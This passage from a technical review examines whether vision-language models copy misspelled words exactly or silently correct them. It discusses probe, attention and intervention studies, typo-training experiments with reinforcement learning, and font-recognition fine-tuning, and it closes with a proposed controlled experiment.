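| Letters in the word | Words | Rewritten | Copied exactly (%) | Average similarity at layer 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 66 | 5 | 72.7 | 0.607 |
| 5 | 72 | 6 | 68.1 | 0.584 |
| 6 | 70 | 7 | 61.4 | 0.578 |
| 7 | 63 | 2 | 71.4 | 0.475 |
| 8–9 | 86 | 0 | 76.7 | 0.458 |
| 10 or more | 52 | 0 | 61.5 | 0.391 |

Lee and colleagues describe a sharp cutoff between seven and eight letters, but the counts are too small to distinguish a cutoff from a gradual decline. If the model rewrote eight- and nine-letter words as often as seven-letter ones, a sample of 86 would still contain no rewritten words about 6% of the time. The model didn't copy long words more accurately than shorter ones. It got 38% of the longest words wrong, but nearly all of those errors were near misses.

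The length result may apply only to heavily scrambled words, since related Qwen models rarely preserved the one-letter errors in CHAOS-Bench.

Word length could explain why similarity and rewriting go together. A short word has fewer letters to move, so scrambling it may change the model's state less and also leave the original word easier to guess. The published counts allow a partial check. Of the 20 rewritten words, 18 had four to six letters, out of 208 scrambles of that length. Even if the most similar group contained only words of that length, it would hold about half of the 208, so we would expect about nine of the 18 there from length alone. At least 17 were in that group, so length does not fully explain the link between similarity and rewriting.

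In about 4% of the damaged cases, the model gave an unrelated word, often one prominent elsewhere on the page. For example, it answered "keto" for "health" on a page about a keto diet. In most of these cases, it probably failed to find the highlighted word. It also gave unrelated words for 2.8% of the intact words, and the published examples show the same wrong answer for all three kinds of damage. Lee and colleagues instead argue that heavy damage made the word unreadable and the model guessed from the page's topic.

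### Whether similarity causes rewriting

Lee and colleagues conclude that rewriting depends on how far the damage moves the model's state. A simpler explanation is that the two measurements overlap, because the last prompt token's state at the final layer largely determines the first token of the answer. If the model is about to write "problem" for both the damaged and the intact word, its final-layer states for the two words should be similar, whatever caused the rewriting. Similarity at an earlier layer would be better evidence of a cause, but the analysis by groups covers only layer 35.

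The attention results are also hard to interpret. Lee and colleagues argue that the model pays more attention to damaged words, so it rewrites them despite detecting the damage. But the attention ratios are averages over all the damaged words, and the model rewrote only a few of those, so they don't show that it paid extra attention to the words it rewrote. In the group with nearly all the rewritten scrambles, attention to the highlighted word was about a quarter lower than in the least similar group, possibly because short words cover fewer image patches.

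*When Semantics Mislead Vision* (2025) links weak attention to errors of this kind. In two VLMs reading text in photographs, Qwen2.5-VL and Mini-Monkey, the layers that attended less to the text were more prone to replacing it with something more meaningful. The study compared layers rather than words, so it doesn't directly contradict Lee and colleagues, but it is a reason not to rule out attention as a cause.

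Testing whether a model's internal state causes its answer requires changing the state and seeing whether the answer changes. Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Where Vision Becomes Text*, did this for reading in general, using models including Qwen3-VL-4B. They compared each model's states for photographs containing text with its states for copies with the text painted out, to find the directions in which text changes the state most. They then removed those directions while the model answered questions about the text.

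Removing these directions at layer 18 lowered accuracy by about 70 percentage points, and the effect was strongest at layers 16 to 20, where the states in Lee and colleagues' probe begin to separate. The model could still do other visual tasks, and its accuracy at counting objects rose from 91.4% to 95.7% when Steinberg and Gal removed the directions at layers 17 to 19.

The experiment shows that reading depends on information passing through those layers, at least for signs and labels in photographs. On two other collections, the largest effects were at layers 30 and 4, respectively, and in InternVL3.5-4B the largest effect was usually at layer 2. Steinberg and Gal didn't test misspellings, so it is unknown whether a similar intervention would stop a model from rewriting them.

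The mechanism may also differ between models. Karamolegkou and colleagues measured how much the image contributed to each token that a model wrote, which they call image gain:

image gain = log p(token given image and prompt) − log p(token given prompt alone)

A gain near zero means that the model was about as likely to write the token without seeing the page. In transcripts of real Greek scans, olmOCR-2-7B had a gain 0.31 lower when it replaced a whole word with another than when it got an accent wrong, which suggests that it was guessing the replaced words from the preceding text. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the gain was 0.68 higher for replaced words, and for Qwen3-VL-2B there was no clear difference. In Arabic, replaced words had the lower median gain in all three models. Because these results differ by model and language, Lee and colleagues' probe of one model reading English is a weak basis for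 conclusions about VLMs in general.

### Similarity between clean and damaged sentences in SeeTok

As evidence of robustness, Xing and colleagues reported how similar the encoding of a clean sentence was to that of a damaged copy. They tested six examples, each once as tokens and once as an image. Similarity was higher for images in all six, ranging from 0.81 to 0.92, compared with 0.53 to 0.71 for tokens. For the sentence beginning "Teh mornnig sun fltierd", it was 0.90 with images and 0.53 with tokens.

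A high similarity score doesn't guarantee that the meaning survived. One clean sentence describes a woman sipping her coffee and "savoring the rich aroma and warmth". The damaged copy replaces "coffee" with "java" and ends "the rich people warmth and". Its similarity to the original as an image is 0.86, slightly below the 0.92 for a copy with ordinary typos.

The scores also lack a baseline, such as the similarity between two unrelated sentences drawn in the same small type. That similarity may be fairly high because both are dark marks on a pale strip. Without a baseline, it is hard to know how much of the difference between 0.53 and 0.90 reflects the typos. These scores can't be compared with those from Lee and colleagues' probe, which measured the model's state just before it answered.

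High similarity between a model's representations of a misspelled word and the correct spelling helps with question answering, which fits SeeTok's smaller losses on damaged questions. But it can be a problem in exact transcription. If the vision encoder produced exactly the same numbers for "prbolem" and "problem", the rest of the model could not tell which spelling was in the image.

With a similarity as high as 0.90, the encoder could have discarded the misspelling or stored it in a few numbers, because the score averages over many numbers. For example, if one number in a list of 1,000 ones changes to −1, the similarity between the old and new lists is 998/1,000, or 0.998, yet a later layer that relies on that number receives the opposite value. Training a simple classifier to identify the exact spelling from the encoder's output would help to distinguish the two cases.

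### Spelling and meaning in the vision encoder

The probe and the intervention both examined layers in the language model. Wang and Ma (2025), in *Textural or Textual*, asked whether the vision encoder's layers represent what a written word means or only what it looks like. To separate the two, they built a set of synonym pairs, which share a meaning but look different, and paronym pairs, which look alike but differ in meaning.

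In the early layers, appearance and meaning competed. Later layers were better at separating words by meaning, mostly because they were better at telling similar spellings apart, but the separation was clear only in the final block of layers. Over the same later layers, intrinsic dimension fell. This is roughly how many independent numbers are needed to describe the states at a layer.

A misspelling resembles a paronym, since "prbolem" looks much like "problem". Wang and Ma tested pairs of real words, but if their result extends to misspellings, most of the encoder processes the two as similar shapes and only its final part relates them to a known word. Wang and Ma also found that fine-tuning the final block helped the model distinguish meaningful words from meaningless text patterns and made it more resistant to typographic attacks. Such training might also help a model notice misspellings,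 but they didn't test this.

*Disentangling Visual and Written Concepts in CLIP* studied CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a piece of text. CLIP's image encoder was good at matching nonsense words, which suggests that it processes letters separately from meaning. If the encoders in today's VLMs do the same, they could pass a misspelling on intact, and the language model could then correct it.

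According to Steinberg and Gal, Qwen3-VL passes information from three depths of the vision encoder into the first three layers of the language model, instead of only from the end. Details of letter shape from the middle of the encoder could therefore reach the language model even if the final block is organised more by meaning. That would fit the probe, in which Qwen3-VL-4B copied most of the damaged words exactly. However, no published study appears to have followed a misspelled word through both the vision encoder and the language model.

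## Training experiments, including training on synthetic typos

Most of the robustness results so far come from models trained on correctly spelled text. SeeTok's training instructions contained no added typos, and Tang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and PIXEL on undamaged examples, so typo training can't explain how those models handled typos.

There is little direct evidence about training on images that contain typos. *Language Modelling with Pixels* fine-tuned PIXEL on damaged text, but tested it on the same kinds of damage. In the most informative experiment on VLMs, Wang and colleagues trained two small models to copy misspelled words exactly.

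### Training a VLM to copy one-letter errors

Wang and colleagues made training pages with misspelled words from the source files of academic papers. On each page, a program chose three or four words of at least four letters and replaced one lower-case letter in each, so that "worsen" might become "wcrsen". It left headings, captions, tables and formulas alone, and the reference transcript kept the errors. These pages made up two fifths of the 14,400 training pages, so they contained about 20,000 misspelled words. The rest were ordinary documents with no planted errors.

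The simplest method was supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to output the reference transcript. The alternative was reinforcement learning. The model transcribes each page eight times, a program gives each attempt a reward between 0 and 1, and training makes the better attempts more likely. On ordinary pages the reward is edit-distance similarity. On pages with planted errors it is:

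reward = 0.5 × edit-distance similarity + 0.5 × share of misspelled words copied exactly

The second term matters because correcting a typo barely affects edit distance. On a page of 3,000 characters, a model that corrects three one-letter errors and copies everything else has a similarity of 0.999. With the second term, its reward drops from 1 to about 0.5. The plain-text reward in *HunyuanOCR-1.5* uses edit distance without such a term, so it would hardly penalise the same corrections.

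Two further methods added a "teacher", a copy of the original model that had been trained to copy text on 200,000 examples. The teacher receives the correct transcript as text, without the page image, and guides the student's choice of each token. Its influence stays constant in one method and fades in the other as the student's rewards rise, to about 18% of full strength at an average reward of 0.5 and under 2% at 0.9.

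The table shows percentages, except for the last column, which is a 0-to-100 score for converting ordinary document pages.

| Model | Training | CHAOS-Bench errors copied | GlitchText errors copied | GlitchText errors corrected | Document score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | None | 4.02 | 76.48 | 14.94 | 80.06 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | Supervised | 37.63 | 82.20 | 10.71 | 90.29 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | Reinforcement | 51.47 | 91.30 | 4.21 | 90.80 |
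| Qwen3.5-2B | Reinforcement, constant teacher | 55.49 | 91.31 | 3.14 | 90.90 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | Reinforcement, fading teacher | 59.92 | 93.39 | 3.40 | 91.18 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | None | 2.35 | 83.91 | 8.28 | 46.39 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | Supervised | 38.04 | 87.75 | 7.00 | 87.97 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | Reinforcement | 52.55 | 88.33 | 4.39 | 89.86 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | Reinforcement, constant teacher | 41.67 | 89.26 | 4.69 | 87.67 |
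| Qwen3-VL-2B | Reinforcement, fading teacher | 56.37 | 92.15 | 3.59 | 90.00 |

These are large gains from a short training run. The highest CHAOS-Bench score in *HunyuanOCR-1.5*'s comparison of models was 14.15, and even plain supervised training reached more than twice that. The teacher's contribution is less certain, since the constant version lowered Qwen3-VL-2B's score by 11 points.

The experiment has no control group trained on the same pages with correct spelling, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the typos. Qwen3-VL-2B's document score almost doubled, so part of its gain on CHAOS-Bench may come from skipping less of each page. GlitchText is better evidence that the typos mattered, because its passages are on a plain background and layout is less of an obstacle. Qwen3.5-2B's rate of correcting errors on GlitchText fell by about three quarters. The higher document scores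 don't prove that the typos didn't hurt document reading, because a control group might have scored even higher.

### Performance outside the training recipe

Wang and colleagues also tested Qwen3.5-2B, trained with reinforcement learning alone, on 1,000 new pages with errors inserted by the program used for training. The model copied 98.06% of the misspelled words on these pages, but 51.47% on CHAOS-Bench. Both tests use academic pages with one wrong letter per damaged word, and the model scored similarly on them before training (7.18% and 4.02%). Much of what it learned was evidently specific to the training pages, perhaps to their layouts or to the letter swaps the program made most often.

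The model improved quickly on the training recipe, reaching 94.16% after a third of the training. The average number of tokens it used to write each damaged word rose from 1.22 at the start to 3.79 at the end, apparently because it had learned to spell these words out in small pieces.

This change may also have made the teacher look worse than it was. By the end of training, the teacher assigned a much lower probability than the student did to 10,273 tokens that the student had predicted correctly. In 43% of these cases, the teacher's top prediction was also consistent with the correct text, and probably only divided the word differently. In 56%, it conflicted with the correct text, even though the teacher had been given the transcript.

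All the errors added to the training data were single-letter replacements. The study gives no separate results for scrambled letters, inserted letters or errors that people made naturally. GlitchText's scores are averaged across Chinese and English, so they don't show whether training on Latin letters helped with Chinese characters.

Methods that leave a model's weights unchanged have been less dependable than training. Karamolegkou and colleagues tried two, VCD and M3ID, which compare a model's predictions with and without a usable image and favour the words that depend on the image. M3ID lowered the median character error rates of two Qwen models by 1.06 and 1.73 points on real scans of Greek books, but raised them by 7.76 and 2.91 points on scans of Arabic books. VCD had no significant effect on the Greek scans and helped with the Arabic ones.

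### Training on blur, fonts and layouts

Other researchers have trained models on images that are hard to read but correctly spelled. For *Hawkeye*, Tang and Shin (2026) paid people to film packaging, books and other objects with text while walking backwards. The text is legible at the start of each video and tiny or blurred by the end, so the opening frame supplies the correct answer for the later ones. They fine-tuned Qwen3-VL on 6,734 of these frames. On videos not used in training, the score for correct words rose from 57% to 70% for the 4-billion-parameter version and from 61% to 70% for the 8-billion-parameter version.

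Tang and Shin want the model to use context. In their example, a model should read "Dosage" on a blurred medicine bottle even if it can't make out the D or the g. Such training strengthens the guessing that Wang and colleagues tried to suppress, so it could plausibly make a model worse at copying a misprinted label.

Handwriting recognition seems to benefit from variety in synthetic training images. *How Far Can Synthetic Data Take Thai OCR?* (2026) removed features from synthetic training pages one at a time. Without varied fonts, the median character error rate on one handwriting collection rose from 43.99% to 49.86%. Without the two-dimensional page layout, it rose to 58.40%. The error rate on printed pages stayed at about 5% throughout, so a test on print alone would have missed the difference.

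VLM developers already routinely distort rendered text. *Youtu-VL* (2026) describes millions of synthetic training images with blur, noise, rotation and paper textures, none of which alters the spelling. *Error Patterns in Historical OCR* (2026) also includes spelling variants in its training set for eighteenth-century books. About 65,000 of the set's roughly 195,000 line images are synthetic, and these supply rare letter shapes, unusual spellings and worn print. Because the training set mixes all of these, a model's overall accuracy can't show what the spellings contributed.

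No published study seems to have trained a model on cut or bent letters and then tested it on a different distortion. Peng and colleagues came closest by training models on text hidden in pictures. That training carried over only partly to other material, as the typo training did.

### What fine-tuning repaired in font recognition

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned three of the VLMs from their font test on 3,000 synthetic images paired with questions and answers. They used LoRA, as Xing and colleagues did, and trained 0.2% to 0.3% of each model's parameters. The training images came from the same generator as the test images but used different text. The table shows percent accuracy before and after fine-tuning. Guessing would score 25%.

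| Model | Font family | Size | Style (bold, italic) | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 35.2 → 46.0 | 44.4 → 66.4 | 27.6 → 27.6 | 97.6 → 98.0 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 36.8 → 52.8 | 39.2 → 60.0 | 28.8 → 30.4 | 99.6 → 100 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 36.0 → 43.6 | 34.4 → 34.4 | 30.4 → 31.2 | 89.2 → 94.8 |

Fine-tuning made the two smaller models much better at judging size and moderately better at naming fonts. All three models remained close to guessing on style. The 32B model gained less, but Zhou and colleagues had to store its weights at low precision to fit it on one graphics processor, so its results aren't directly comparable with those of the smaller models.

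They conclude that the vision encoder already contained information about size and font family, which the models had never learned to report. This is reasonable, since so little training produced such large gains. Their other conclusion, that recognising bold and italic may need a new kind of encoder, is weaker. The weights they adapted appear to belong to the language model, so the encoder probably did not change. Training the encoder too, or using many more examples, would be an obvious step before redesigning it.

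The gains were smaller on a separate benchmark with 15 fonts, where random guessing scores 6.7%. Qwen3-VL 8B rose from 9.6% to 13.1% after fine-tuning. Some of the benchmark's images contain text that spells the name of a different font, such as the words "Times New Roman" drawn in Arial. All the fine-tuned models still scored at chance on those images, because they could read the words and the meaning overrode the appearance of the letters.

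This resembles a VLM reading "prbolem" as "problem", except that here the text's meaning conflicts with its font. The font training images seem to have contained no such conflicts, and Zhou and colleagues suggest adding some. Wang and colleagues' training did contain conflicts between the image and the expected word, which may be why it changed how the models handled them.

### Earlier noise training with tokens

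Machine translation researchers added typos to training text years before anyone did so with VLMs. In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk found that a system trained on one kind of error mostly handled that kind but did poorly on others. Training only on synthetic errors helped little with natural ones. A character-based system trained on several kinds of error at once learned to handle them all.

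Their "natural" errors were somewhat artificial, though, because a program inserted real misspellings from lists into clean sentences. Sperduti and Moreo classify them as hybrid in their survey for this reason. The misspellings are realistic, but they are not necessarily in the places where people make them.

Karpukhin and colleagues got a more encouraging result in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019). Adding a modest amount of random insertions, deletions, replacements and swaps to the training text made translation much more robust to misspellings collected from Wikipedia's editing history, without making it worse on clean text. The two studies are compatible if variety matters more than realism, because a mixture of simple errors covers more of the ways a real word can be misspelled than any single type of error does.

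Salesky and colleagues switched to pixels partly because they doubted that training could cover every kind of noise. They still expected that training their image-based system on noise, and on more fonts and type sizes, would make it even more robust, but they left that for future work.

A different approach is to remove the order of a word's inner letters. For the BERT experiment described earlier, Sperduti and Moreo sorted these letters alphabetically, so that "embedding" became "ebddeimng". Every scramble of a word's inner letters then produces the same string, so scrambling them doesn't change the model's input. The method works only on digital text. An image would have to go through OCR first, and the sorting would then discard the original letter order, which a faithful transcript has to keep.

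Interest in such methods has declined since large language models arrived. Sperduti and Moreo's survey reports few new methods and suggests that experiments on large models cost too much. The training text of large models probably also contains many real misspellings, so these models get some noise training by accident.

### The choice of training target

An image of the sentence "We cannot solve this prbolem today" can be used to train a model to correct the typo (target "problem"), copy the misspelled word exactly (target "prbolem") or answer a question about when the problem can't be solved (target "today").

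Models usually learn by reducing a loss of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the target. If a model reading "prbolem" gives "problem" a probability of 0.8 and "prbolem" 0.15, the loss is 0.22 when the target is "problem" and 1.90 when it is "prbolem". Training for exact copying therefore pushes strongly against the model's tendency to correct the typo, while training for correction slightly reinforces it.

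If half the training examples keep a typo and half correct it, all under the same prompt, the model minimizes its average loss by giving each spelling a probability of 0.5. It would then be right half the time on either task. Separate prompts for copying and correcting avoid this because the model can learn a different response to each.

Whether a model should be trained to transcribe the characters as they appear or to recover the intended word depends on the use. *Learning the Legibility of Visual Text Perturbations* (2023) reports that TrOCR, an OCR model, reads an image of "Mex!(0" as exactly that. The paper counts this as a failure because its aim is to recover the intended "Mexico", but an archivist would want the literal transcription.

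Question answering is an attractive way to train for robustness because it doesn't require deciding whether the model should copy or correct a misspelling. But it doesn't directly train the model on spelling, so the model could get better at answering misspelled questions without getting better at copying them, and might even get worse at it.

### A test that would isolate typo training

A useful experiment would fine-tune four copies of one VLM on the same questions. Two copies would receive the questions as tokens and two as images. Within each pair, one would train on clean text and the other on text with typos, for the same number of steps. All four would then answer questions with kinds of typos absent from training. If training used swapped and replaced letters, for example, the test could use scrambled letters, inserted letters, lookalike characters and misspellings collected from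 real users.

Typo training would help images more than tokens if this quantity were positive:

(image score after typo training − image score after clean training) − (token score after typo training − token score after clean training)

If typo training raised accuracy on the new damage from 60% to 66% with images and from 68% to 72% with tokens, the gain would be 2 points larger with images. With 2,000 questions, the standard error of that difference would be about 2 points if the four scores were independent. Giving all four copies the same questions should reduce it, but several thousand questions and several training runs of each copy would still be advisable, given how much PIXEL's results varied between runs.

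The four copies should also answer clean questions, to show whether the training made them worse at those. Exact copying needs a separate experiment on images, with the errors kept in the target and a control group trained on the same pages without the errors. Wang and colleagues' study lacked that control. Adding it would take fairly little compute, since their training ran for only 300 steps on models with 2 billion parameters.
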